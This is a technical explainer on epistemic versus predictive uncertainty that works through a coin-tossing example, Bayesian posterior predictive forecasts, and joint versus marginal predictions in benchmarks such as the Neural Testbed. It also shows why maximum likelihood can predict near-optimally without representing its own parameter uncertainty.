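# Epistemic versus predictive uncertainty: why good predictors such as maximum likelihood may not know how much they do not know

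## What it means for a predictor to know how much it does not know

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the process that generates the data, and more data would reduce it. If a statistical model describes that process with a parameter, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the parameter. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in an outcome that would remain even for someone who knew the process exactly. Predictive uncertainty is the total uncertainty about the next observation. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate is doubtful.

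People who build predictors mostly judge them by how well they forecast observations outside the training data. A predictor can do nearly as well as possible on that test and still give no estimate of how wrong its parameters may be. In *On Uncertainty Quantification for Near-Bayes Optimal Algorithms*, Wang and Holmes (2024) give the example of maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting a model to data. A single coin that has shown 7 heads in 10 tosses is enough to introduce all the terms needed to state their claim exactly.

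### Two forecasts from one coin

Let θ be the coin's chance of heads, and suppose the tosses are independent with the same θ. A given sequence with 7 heads and 3 tails then has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The likelihood is this expression as a function of θ, with the data held fixed. It equals 0.00098 at θ = 0.5, 0.00222 at θ = 0.7 and 0.00048 at θ = 0.9.

The maximum likelihood estimate is the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood is 7/θ − 3/(1 − θ), which is zero at θ = 0.7, so the estimate is the observed frequency of heads. A plug-in prediction treats the estimate as if it were the true parameter, so here it gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the eleventh toss. A predictor that uses a single estimate, with no distribution over parameters, is called a point predictor.

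The Bayesian route starts from a prior, a probability distribution over θ chosen before the data arrive. The uniform prior gives every value between 0 and 1 the same density. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that its total probability is 1. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters after the data:

p(θ | data) = 1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³

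This is the Beta(8, 4) distribution, with mean 8/12, or 0.667, and standard deviation 0.131. Its middle 95% runs from about 0.39 to 0.89, so after ten tosses the coin could still be fair or heavily loaded.

To forecast the next toss, a Bayesian averages the model's forecasts over the posterior. The outcome is the posterior predictive distribution:

P(heads | data) = ∫ θ p(θ | data) dθ = 8/12 ≈ 0.667

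With a uniform prior, k heads in n tosses give a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss is heads, which is Laplace's rule of succession. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) derives the rule this way and notes that the forecast is also the posterior mean of θ, the coin's probability of heads. The two coincide only when forecasting a single toss, and this can hide the difference between estimating a parameter and predicting an outcome. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) treats the maximum likelihood value mainly as an estimate of the unknown parameter, and the Bayesian value as a genuine predictive probability that already includes the uncertainty about θ. In Laplace's own problem, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, the maximum likelihood estimate is exactly 1 after n sunrises in n mornings,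 while the rule of succession stays below 1 for every n.

For the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10, the two forecasts are 0.700 and 0.667. The difference is usually of order one over the number of observations, according to *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry* (2015), so it shrinks quickly with more data. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecasts would be 0.7000 and 0.6996.

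### Scoring a forecast

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. If the eleventh toss lands heads, the log loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.357 for the plug-in prediction and 0.405 for the posterior predictive forecast. If it lands tails, the losses are 1.204 and 1.099. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that the total log loss over a sequence is also the length of that sequence when it is encoded with a code based on the forecasts.

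Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, split the expected log loss for a coin into two terms. If the true bias is θ and the forecast is p, then

expected loss = H(θ) + D(θ ‖ p)

Here H(θ) = −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ) is the entropy of the toss, a loss that even a forecaster who knew θ would incur. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, θ ln(θ/p) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − p)), which is the extra loss from forecasting with the wrong probability and is zero only when p = θ. If the coin's true bias is 0.6, the entropy is 0.673, and the extra loss is 0.023 for the plug-in prediction and 0.010 for the posterior predictive one. If the true bias is 0.75, the plug-in prediction does better, with an extra loss of 0.006 against 0.016. Neither forecast is better for every θ, and in these cases the extra loss of both is small compared with the entropy.

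The plug-in prediction fails badly when every toss lands the same way. If all ten tosses land heads, the estimate is 1, the forecast gives tails a probability of zero, and a single tail incurs an infinite log loss. Under a uniform prior, ten tosses all agree with probability 2/11. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that such a run has positive probability at every sample size whenever θ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The plug-in rule's expected log loss is therefore infinite at every sample size. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts gives a Bayesian forecast that has a lower expected log loss at every such θ. Whether maximum likelihood predicts well therefore depends on the loss and the sample size.

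### How much of the uncertainty is ignorance

Write Y = 1 for heads on the next toss and Y = 0 for tails. For a given θ the variance of Y is θ(1 − θ). Since θ is itself uncertain, the law of total variance adds a second term:

Var(Y | data) = E[θ(1 − θ) | data] + Var(θ | data)

0.222 = 0.205 + 0.017

The first term on the right is aleatoric. It is the variance that would remain, on average over the posterior, if we knew the true bias. The second term is epistemic and equals the square of the posterior standard deviation, 0.131.

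The epistemic share is exactly one thirteenth, even though the posterior is wide, running from 0.39 to 0.89. The share is small because an error of 0.13 in the bias adds only its square to the variance of the next toss, while a single toss of any coin that is not heavily loaded has a variance not far below a quarter. Under a uniform prior, the share is 1/(n + 3) regardless of the outcomes. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the epistemic part would have dropped to 0.0002, with the aleatoric part still at 0.210.

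Entropy allows a matching split. Take the entropy of the posterior predictive forecast and subtract the entropy that would remain, on average, if θ were no longer in doubt:

H(Y | data) − E[H(Y | θ) | data] = I(Y; θ | data)

0.637 − 0.597 = 0.040

These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The difference I(Y; θ | data) is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameter. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the model's parameters reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

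| Measure | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.222 | 0.205 | 0.017 | 7.7% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.637 | 0.597 | 0.040 | 6.2% |

The choice of loss determines which of the two measures to use. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines a forecaster's uncertainty as the loss that the forecaster expects from the best available action. This uncertainty is the variance under squared error and the entropy under log loss. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as expected regret, which is how much worse the Bayesian forecast will do, on average, than a forecast by someone who knows the parameter. In the coin example, expected regret is the variance of θ under squared error and the mutual information under log loss. The 0.017 and the 0.040 therefore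 both measure how much the expected loss on the next toss would fall if someone revealed the bias.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the next toss should also reduce the entropy of the posterior over θ by 0.040 nats on average. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used this to choose training data for neural networks. On three toy problems, each run for 150 rounds, they compared picking the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty against picking those with the highest total uncertainty. On a problem whose noise varied with the input, picking by epistemic uncertainty gave a test log-likelihood of −1.79, against −1.92 for total uncertainty (higher is better). On a simulated control problem, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57. On the third problem they were about equal, −2.04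 and −2.06, because epistemic and total uncertainty rose and fell together.

Any such split depends on the model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modeling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and the inputs. A model of the coin that included the speed and spin of each toss would leave less randomness unexplained but have more parameters to learn. The figure of 0.017 also assumes that the model is right. If somebody swapped the coin halfway through, the posterior over a single θ would not capture the resulting uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss this gap with almost the same example. Researchers also disagree about which quantity to call "epistemic", though in a parametric model with a stated prior, the spread of the posterior is the usual starting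 point.

### The claim about near-optimal predictors

Wang and Holmes consider an algorithm A that turns a dataset into a parameter estimate. They imagine the learning problem itself as a random draw from a task distribution. For the coin, this could be a bag of coins with different biases, from which someone has picked one and tossed it ten times. An algorithm is near-Bayes-optimal if its average loss over the task distribution is close to the lowest that any algorithm could reach:

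average loss of A on a new observation ≤ lowest achievable average loss + εₙ

The average is over tasks, datasets of size n from each task, and the new observation, and εₙ is the algorithm's shortfall. The task distribution serves as a correct prior. Someone who knew this distribution could compute the posterior and use it to minimize the average loss.

The inequality constrains how well the estimate predicts, but it does not require A to return the width of the posterior. Wang and Holmes therefore write that algorithms that are near-optimal for prediction "may have no sense of epistemic uncertainty at ...", and they give maximum likelihood as an example. They add that for regular parametric models, maximum likelihood can be near-Bayes-optimal as the sample grows, while its predictions from small samples may leave a good deal of room for improvement. Franc and Paplham make much the same point.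 Maximum likelihood accounts for aleatoric uncertainty, and under suitable conditions the epistemic uncertainty vanishes with enough data, but the method does not represent how much epistemic uncertainty is left at any given moment.

In the coin example, the plug-in prediction of 0.7 implies a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the next toss, close to the Bayesian total of 0.222. But the plug-in predictor treats all of the 0.21 as aleatoric. It has no distribution over θ, so it cannot provide the posterior standard deviation of 0.131 or the mutual information, which requires θ to be random. Scoring well on single tosses does little to reveal this omission. Wang and Holmes attribute the difficulty to the fact that epistemic uncertainty concerns many future observations jointly, while ordinary prediction concerns one.

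The claim is only about what an algorithm returns. Someone might still be able to work out the missing spread with further steps, using the same data or the algorithm's behavior. Wang and Holmes themselves propose a procedure for doing this.

Only the epistemic part matters when deciding whether to gather more data, because more tosses can shrink the 0.017 but cannot reduce the randomness of the coin. Maximum likelihood gives the same estimate, 0.7, after 7 heads in 10 tosses as after 700 in 1,000, although the posterior standard deviation is about nine times larger in the first case and we would learn far more from another hundred tosses.

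## Why a forecast of one observation cannot show how much is unknown

Two people can make the same forecast of a coin's next toss while knowing very different amounts about the coin. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters. One is sure that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3. The other believes that the coin always lands the same way, with probability 2/3 that it is always heads and 1/3 that it is always tails. Both give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss.

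The two forecasters disagree about longer runs. For the sure forecaster, ten tails in a row have a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.000017. For the all-or-nothing forecaster, the probability is 1/3, because a coin that lands tails once always will. The Beta(8, 4) posterior for the coin that showed 7 heads in 10 tosses also has a mean of 2/3, and it gives ten tails an intermediate probability of 0.00081.

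| | Sure that θ = 2/3 | Beta(8, 4) posterior | Always heads or always tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Two tails in a row | 0.111 | 0.128 | 0.333 |
| One head and one tail | 0.444 | 0.410 | 0 |
| Ten tails in a row | 0.000017 | 0.00081 | 0.333 |
| Standard deviation of θ | 0 | 0.131 | 0.471 |

A score for a single forecast depends only on the stated probability and the outcome. All three forecasts are 0.667, so they get the same log loss, or any other such score, however the coin lands. Testing on more coins does not distinguish them if each coin is tossed only once. All three also give the next toss the same variance, 0.222, though the sure forecaster attributes all of it to chance and the all-or-nothing forecaster attributes it all to ignorance.

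A marginal prediction is a probability distribution for one future observation. A joint prediction is a probability distribution for several future observations together, including how they depend on one another. The three forecasters differ only in their joint predictions.

### What each further toss reveals

If θ were known, the tosses would be independent and k heads in a row would have probability θᵏ. Averaging over the posterior gives

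P(next k tosses all heads | data) = E[θᵏ | data]

The right-hand side is the k-th moment of the posterior. For k = 1 it is the mean, so every posterior with the same mean gives the same forecast. For k = 2 it also brings in the spread, through the covariance of the two tosses:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | data) = E[θ² | data] − E[θ | data]² = Var(θ | data)

For the Beta(8, 4) posterior this is 0.017, the epistemic part of the variance. Dividing it by the total variance of 0.222 gives 1/13, which is both the correlation between two future tosses and the epistemic share of the variance. The correlation is 0 for the sure forecaster and 1 for the all-or-nothing forecaster.

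Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* that each additional toss brings in exactly one new moment. They give the example of a nuclear plant with four redundant safety components. Two engineers agree that a component fails 10% of the time on average. One is certain of that rate, so for her the probability that all four fail together is 0.0001. The other thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which makes the probability about 0.00065, more than six times as high.

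If a forecaster gives tails probability q on the next toss, its probability for k tails in a row can be anywhere from qᵏ to q. The upper limit is q because a run of k tails requires the first toss to be tails, and the lower limit is qᵏ because uncertainty about θ can raise the probability of a run but not lower it. The two forecasters of Wen and colleagues give the two extremes of this range.

Ignorance of θ also matters far more for totals than for single outcomes. Under the Beta(8, 4) posterior, the number of heads in the next 100 tosses has a standard deviation of 13.8, against 4.7 for the sure forecaster. The epistemic share of the variance is 8% for one toss and 89% for the total of 100, because chance errors partly cancel while an error in θ affects every toss in the same direction. The difference appears more slowly in log loss. If the Beta(8, 4) posterior is right, its average advantage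 over the sure forecast is zero for one toss, 0.003 nats over two tosses and 0.096 nats over ten.

The way a forecaster learns can also imply a joint prediction, because the probability of two heads is the probability of the first head times the probability of a second head after seeing the first. Under the Beta(8, 4) posterior, a head raises the forecast from 0.667 to 0.692 and a tail lowers it to 0.615. Two heads therefore have probability 0.667 × 0.692 = 0.462. That exceeds the sure forecaster's 0.444 by 0.017, which is again the posterior variance. The sure forecaster would not change its forecast after a toss, and the all-or-nothing forecaster would change its forecast to 0 or 1. A single forecast, without any updating, does not show how much it would change after a toss.

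### De Finetti's theorem

So far θ has been an assumption, although nobody ever observes it directly. A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 shows where it comes from. A sequence is exchangeable if its joint probability does not depend on the order of the observations, so that heads, heads, tails is as probable as tails, heads, heads. De Finetti proved that every endless exchangeable sequence of heads and tails has the same probabilities as a two-stage process. First, draw a bias θ from some distribution Π. Then toss a coin with that bias over and over. In symbols, for any sequence with s heads in n tosses,

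P(sequence) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dΠ(θ)

Only one distribution Π satisfies this, and θ is the long-run proportion of heads. Someone who judges the order of the tosses irrelevant therefore already has a distribution over θ, even if they have never thought of the coin as having a bias. This result requires an infinite sequence. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both in turn. The two orders are equally probable, but the colors always differ, so the covariance between the draws is negative. No distribution over θ could produce this, because the covariance would then equal the variance of θ, which cannot be negative.

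The theorem expresses uncertainty about a parameter in terms of observable events. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that the probabilities of runs of every length determine the posterior. Simple algebra converts these probabilities into all the moments, which determine the whole distribution of a quantity between 0 and 1. Forecasts of ten tosses determine only the first ten moments. Wen and colleagues have a similar result for predictions that depend on inputs, such as image labels. Under certain regularity conditions, the error of a joint prediction approaches the error in the distribution over data-generating processes as the number of predicted outcomes grows.

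### Decisions that depend on several outcomes

Wen and colleagues prove that accurate joint predictions are sufficient for good decisions. Suppose a decision-maker earns a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on τ future outcomes, and picks the action with the highest expected reward according to a joint forecast. Let d be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact posterior predictive distribution of those outcomes and the forecast. The expected reward then falls short of the best achievable by at most √(2d). With d = 0.02 nats, the shortfall is at most 0.2. The converse does not hold, since a poor joint forecast can still favor the right action.

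There is no such guarantee for marginal predictions when the reward depends on several outcomes. In one of their examples, a service recommends two films to a stranger and wants the stranger to enjoy at least one. There are two equally common types of viewer. The first film is almost certain to please one type and very unlikely to please the other, and the second film does the reverse, so each has an average chance of 0.5 of being liked. The third and fourth films have chances of 0.73 and 0.5 with one type, and 0.5 and 0.73 with the other, so each averages 0.62. If the service chooses by these averages, it recommends the third and fourth films, and about 13% of viewers will like neither. Almost every viewer would like one of the first two. Whether a viewer likes one film is independent of whether they like another once their type is known, so the dependence comes entirely from not knowing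 the type.

The problem is more serious for an exploring agent, whose actions determine what data it sees. Wen and colleagues describe a game with K actions. All but one are known to pay 1 or 0 with equal probability on each try. The remaining action either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. The best plan is to try that action once, then keep choosing it if it pays 1 and drop it otherwise. The marginal prediction for every action is a 0.5 chance of paying 1, so an agent with only these predictions cannot tell which action is informative and needs on the order of K attempts to find it.

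They also show that good joint predictions are enough for efficient exploration. Their algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling, a method that repeatedly draws one possible world from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that world. Here the algorithm imagines τ future outcomes for every action and infers a possible world from them. If the joint predictions have a divergence of at most ε at every step, then the total loss over T steps, compared with always taking the best action, satisfies

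regret(T) ≤ √(½ K T ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) T

The first term also appears in the bound for exact Thompson sampling and becomes negligible per step as T grows. The other two shrink with longer and more accurate joint predictions. The bound is loose in practice. With ten actions and predictions of ten outcomes, the middle term is 2.2 per step, although the loss per step cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 requires predictions of 5,000 outcomes.

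Another of their theorems concerns learners that are scored only on marginal predictions but must update as data arrive, without storing all past observations. If such a learner's remaining predictions have a total divergence of at most ε, its internal state must retain all but at most ε nats of the information in the data about the joint distribution of future outcomes. For the coin, an estimate of 0.7 is not enough to update on another tail, because the new estimate should be 0.636 after 10 earlier tosses and 0.699 after 1,000. The learner also needs the number of tosses, which reflects how much it still does not know. By the theorem, this information must be somewhere in the state, but the learner may never report it.

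### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that tests how well practical methods make joint predictions. A program creates a random neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units and uses it to assign one of two labels to random points in the plane. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labeled points, under three levels of label noise, and then predicts new labels either one at a time or ten together. The score is the method's extra log loss compared with a forecaster who knows the generating network. Since the program can create any number of problems, methods cannot overfit to a fixed collection of datasets.

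Osband and colleagues compared an ordinary network with six methods that represent uncertainty. They tuned every method on a combination of the two scores.

| Method | Source of variation between predictions | Accuracy | Extra loss, one label | Extra loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | Several networks with different starting weights | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
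| Dropout | Random removal of units | 0.793 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | An approximate posterior over weights | 0.792 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | A second network that generates weights | 0.793 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | An ensemble plus a fixed random network for each member | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic Langevin sampling | Approximate samples from the posterior | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

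On single labels, the best method improves on the ordinary network by about 5%, and the others hardly differ from it. On ten labels, the best three methods have losses 19% to 31% lower than the ordinary network's. The popular methods deep ensembles, dropout and Bayes by backprop remain close to the ordinary network on both scores. An ordinary network treats the ten labels as independent, so its loss on ten is roughly ten times its loss on one.

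The clearest comparison is between the two kinds of ensemble, which differ only in whether they have prior functions. Prior functions are random networks that stay fixed during training and keep the members' predictions different where data are scarce. Adding them barely changed the loss on single labels but cut the loss on joint predictions of ten labels by a quarter. The improvement appeared mainly with small training sets and grew with the number of labels predicted jointly.

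Osband and colleagues then had the methods choose among 1,000 actions by Thompson sampling, leaving out Langevin sampling because it needed too much computation. Over 50,000 steps, methods with better joint predictions lost less reward, while the quality of marginal predictions did not correlate significantly with the reward lost. This is direct evidence that the differences in joint predictions of ten labels matter for exploration. However, the networks that generated the data had the same form as the networks being tested, which may have made good marginal predictions unusually easy.

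A method can make good joint predictions even if its training loss scores outcomes one at a time. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) chooses batches of molecules using joint predictions from epistemic neural networks, a family that includes the epinets discussed later. It relies on fixed prior functions because the marginal loss reduces epistemic uncertainty only near the training data. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), a model learns joint distributions over weather variables from a marginal loss, helped by an architecture that expresses uncertainty by varying the whole forecasting function. In both cases the joint structure depends on the model's design. Dependence between outcomes is not always epistemic, however. Even a forecaster who knew the weather process exactly would predict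 correlated temperatures for neighboring towns, because the same storm hits both. Covariance measures ignorance in the coin example only because the tosses are independent once θ is known.

### Random test inputs and dyadic sampling

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) reported in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* that joint log-likelihoods on random batches of test points add little to marginal ones. Random points usually lie far apart, so their outcomes are almost uncorrelated. The Neural Testbed avoided this problem by using inputs with only two dimensions, where ten random points are often close together.

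Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, illustrate the difficulty using a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias between 0 and 1. Each test input is a coin picked at random, and the outcome is a toss of that coin. A poor forecaster treats all tosses as independent and fair. This is correct unless the same coin comes up twice, which happens only about 4% of the time with 1,000 coins and ten tosses. In that setting, the poor forecaster loses 1.93 nats more than one that knows every coin's bias, and exact Bayesian forecasting reduces this gap by only about 0.0025 nats. In high dimensions, almost every random input is like a new coin.

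Dyadic sampling solves this problem by picking two inputs at random and drawing all ten test inputs from those two, with repetition. With five tosses each of two coins, the Bayesian forecaster's advantage rises from 0.0025 to 0.74 nats. The second input is needed to detect the error of a forecaster who wrongly believes that all the coins share one unknown bias. If a single input were repeated, that forecaster would get a perfect score.

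The effect also appears in logistic regression. With five or more input dimensions, even 10,000 random test inputs did not produce a twofold difference in score between an optimal forecaster and one that always predicted 50%, but ten inputs chosen by dyadic sampling did. When Osband and colleagues increased the testbed to 100 dimensions, ten random inputs gave almost the same results as single predictions, while dyadic sampling again distinguished the methods.

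Osband and colleagues also tested the methods on ten real datasets, including handwritten digits and small photographs. After tuning, the methods did not differ significantly on single labels but differed widely under dyadic sampling, and their scores correlated at 0.94 with those on the synthetic problems. These datasets have only one recorded label for each test input, so a repeated input always has the same label. The test therefore treats the labels as free of noise and cannot check whether a method separates noise from ignorance where labels are ambiguous. Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic and note that a method could do well on it while making poor joint predictions over many different inputs.

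### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 used small networks, and their test inputs came from the same distribution as the training data. In *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025) used hospital records to measure joint log loss for predictions of death in hospital, and made the training data increasingly unrepresentative of the test patients. Some methods, including ensembles and dropout, did well without selection bias but much worse when it was large. Tuning did not solve the problem. Reducing the scale of the prior functions improved an ensemble's predictions for familiar patients but worsened them for unfamiliar ones.

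The methods then received data from a group of patients missing from training. Epinets started with the best predictions for this group but improved less than hypermodels and ensembles with prior functions. Results also varied with the random seed and with when training stopped. A good joint score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about how a method will learn from new data.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies this learning directly. It calls a predictor coherent if its current forecast equals the average of the forecasts it would make after seeing new data drawn from its own predictions. The Beta(8, 4) forecast is coherent, since 0.667 × 0.692 + 0.333 × 0.615 = 0.667. Exact Bayesian updating is always coherent, but approximate methods may not be, however accurate their current predictions are.

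On a benchmark modeled on the Neural Testbed, Reason and colleagues used eight approximate methods to choose which batch of inputs to label next. They computed the expected benefit of each batch with two formulas that give the same result for any coherent predictor. One compares the uncertainty expected after the update with the uncertainty of the current forecast, and the other compares it with the uncertainty of the averaged future forecasts. Over 1,000 random problems, the two formulas always led to the same choice under exact Bayesian updating, but they led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions for the approximate methods. The loss from a differing choice depended on the method's accuracy and not on its degree of incoherence. Bayes by backprop and a transformer-based method were about equally incoherent, yet the loss was 0.030 nats for the first and 0.0035 for the second. Marginal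 accuracy therefore still matters in sequential decisions, although it does not show whether a method's updates are consistent.

### When one forecast is enough

For some decisions, an accurate forecast of one outcome is enough. Wen and colleagues' guarantee for τ = 1 covers any decision whose reward depends on a single outcome, and it requires only an accurate marginal prediction. Suppose a bet costs 0.60 and pays 1 if the next toss lands heads. All three forecasters expect to gain 0.067, so they should accept. Learning the spread of their posteriors would not change that choice.

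The objection no longer holds if the decision-maker can first gather data. Suppose the forecasters can watch one free toss before deciding whether to bet on the next. The all-or-nothing forecaster would bet only after a head, which raises the expected gain from 0.067 to 0.267. The free toss is worthless to the sure forecaster. It is also worthless under the Beta(8, 4) posterior, because the probability of heads would still be 0.615 after a tail, high enough to justify the bet. The value of more data therefore depends on how far the forecast could move and whether that would change the decision, and the 0.667 alone determines neither.

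The objection also fails for anyone responsible for many single forecasts at once. An insurer can set a fair price for each policy from its marginal probability of a claim, but the reserves needed for 100 policies depend on the spread of the total. If the policies share an uncertain claim rate, that spread can be several times larger than it would be for independent claims with the same marginal probabilities.

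## Why maximum likelihood predicts well and reports no uncertainty about its parameters

Wang and Holmes call an algorithm near-Bayes-optimal if its average loss over the task distribution exceeds the lowest achievable average by at most a small εₙ. Usually nobody can write down the task distribution, but there may still be evidence that an algorithm meets this condition. Wang and Holmes describe a practitioner who wants to classify a new collection of images and looks up how well each algorithm did on similar collections. If the past and present collections are loosely like draws from one distribution, good published results suggest a small εₙ.

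A simple case shows how εₙ behaves. Suppose each task is to forecast a measurement that has a normal distribution with unit variance and unknown mean θ. Across tasks, the means themselves follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The maximum likelihood estimate is the sample average. Under log loss, its forecast loses 1/(2n) nats more on average than a forecast by someone who knows θ. The best algorithm shrinks the average toward 0 and loses 1/(2(n + 1/τ²)). The difference is

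εₙ = 1/(2n(1 + nτ²))

With τ = 1, maximum likelihood falls short of the optimum by 0.25 nats after one observation, 0.0045 after ten and 0.00005 after a hundred. With τ = 0.1, the shortfall after ten observations is 0.045, almost all of the estimate's excess loss of 0.050. An algorithm that ignored the data and always answered 0 would have an excess loss of only 0.005. Maximum likelihood becomes near-optimal once the data provide more information about θ than the task distribution does, so the number of observations it needs depends on the tasks.

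### What a regular model requires

The same argument works for many other models. It relies on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-probability of an observation curves as the parameter changes:

I(θ) = −E[∂² ln p(y | θ)/∂θ²]

With d parameters, I(θ) is a d × d matrix. If the estimate θ̂ is close to θ, the excess log loss of the plug-in prediction on one new observation is approximately

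½ (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ I(θ) (θ̂ − θ)

In a regular model, the errors of maximum likelihood are approximately normal in large samples, with covariance I(θ)⁻¹/n. Maximum likelihood is asymptotically efficient, meaning that no other regular estimator has a smaller limiting covariance. If we average the expression above over these errors, the information matrix and its inverse cancel, and the expected excess loss is d/(2n).

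The excess loss of Bayesian forecasts has the same leading term. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (Aslan, 2006) derives it for every prior density that is positive and twice continuously differentiable. Using maximum likelihood instead of one of these priors changes only terms of order 1/n², so for a fixed model, the shortfall of maximum likelihood shrinks faster than the excess loss.

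A regular model has a finite number of parameters that does not grow with the sample. Different parameter values must give different distributions, and the true value must lie inside the range of possible values, not at its edge. The probabilities must vary smoothly with the parameter, and the Fisher information must be finite and invertible. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for smoothness, which is that the square root of the density is differentiable in the parameter and the Fisher information is continuous.

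Waiting times that are uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum θ break the smoothness condition, because θ determines which outcomes are possible. The maximum likelihood estimate is the longest wait so far, and the plug-in prediction gives any longer wait a probability of zero. But the next wait is longer with probability 1/(n + 1), so the expected log loss is infinite however large the sample. The coin's expected loss is also infinite, because the estimate is 0 or 1 when all the tosses so far are identical. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, avoid this problem by including a fictitious first observation in the average.

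A predictor can also do well when its parameter estimate never becomes accurate. Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* gives the example of normal observations with mean μ, variance σ² and the same positive correlation ρ between every pair. We can think of each observation as μ plus a shock common to the whole sequence plus individual noise. The sample average converges to μ plus the common shock, so its error as an estimate of μ has a variance of at least ρσ² however long the sequence. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the estimate would typically stay wrong by about 0.7. The forecasts still approach the correct ones, because every future observation includes the same shock.

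### The cost of treating the estimate as the truth

According to *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (George, Liang and Xu, 2012), plug-in prediction was the conventional approach until 1975. That year John Aitchison proved that, for a normal distribution with unknown mean, a Bayesian forecast with a uniform prior has a lower expected log loss than the plug-in forecast, whatever the true mean. A short calculation shows how this advantage depends on the number of outcomes in the forecast.

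Suppose we have n independent observations from a d-dimensional normal distribution with unknown mean θ and unit variance in every coordinate, and we want to forecast the next m observations jointly. The maximum likelihood estimate of θ is the sample average x̄, and its error in each coordinate has variance 1/n.

The plug-in prediction treats these m observations as independent normals centered on x̄. For two normal distributions with unit variance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is half the squared distance between their means. Each of the m observations therefore adds an expected excess loss of d/(2n), and the total is

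plug-in excess loss = md/(2n)

With a flat prior, the posterior for θ is normal with mean x̄ and variance 1/n in each coordinate. To score the Bayesian forecast, split the m future observations into their average ȳ and their deviations from it. The distribution of the deviations does not depend on θ, so the forecast of the deviations is exactly right and only ȳ contributes. In each coordinate, the true distribution of ȳ has mean θ and variance 1/m, while the forecast has mean x̄ and variance 1/m + 1/n. The divergence between the two is

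½ [ln(1 + m/n) + (1/m + (x̄ − θ)²)/(1/m + 1/n) − 1]

On average (x̄ − θ)² equals 1/n, so the fraction averages 1 and cancels the −1. Over d coordinates this leaves

Bayesian excess loss = (d/2) ln(1 + m/n)

For ten observations of a single coordinate, the excess losses in nats are:

| Outcomes forecast jointly (m) | Plug-in | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
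| 100 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.3 |

For one outcome, the plug-in prediction uses a variance of 1 and the Bayesian forecast uses 1.1. The extra log loss from a small relative error in the variance is roughly proportional to the square of that error, so the difference is only about d/(4n²), or 0.0023 nats here. Even someone who knew θ would lose an average of 1.42 nats per outcome. But for the average of 100 outcomes, the plug-in variance is 0.01 and the Bayesian variance is 0.11, eleven times as large.

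The Bayesian advantage is hard to detect with a benchmark made of single outcomes. Suppose we have many datasets of ten observations, each with its own unknown mean, and score both forecasts on one further outcome per dataset. The difference between the two losses averages 0.0023 nats but has a standard deviation of 0.071 across datasets, so we would need about 3,600 datasets for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. If we jointly scored 100 outcomes per dataset, about 14 datasets would be enough.

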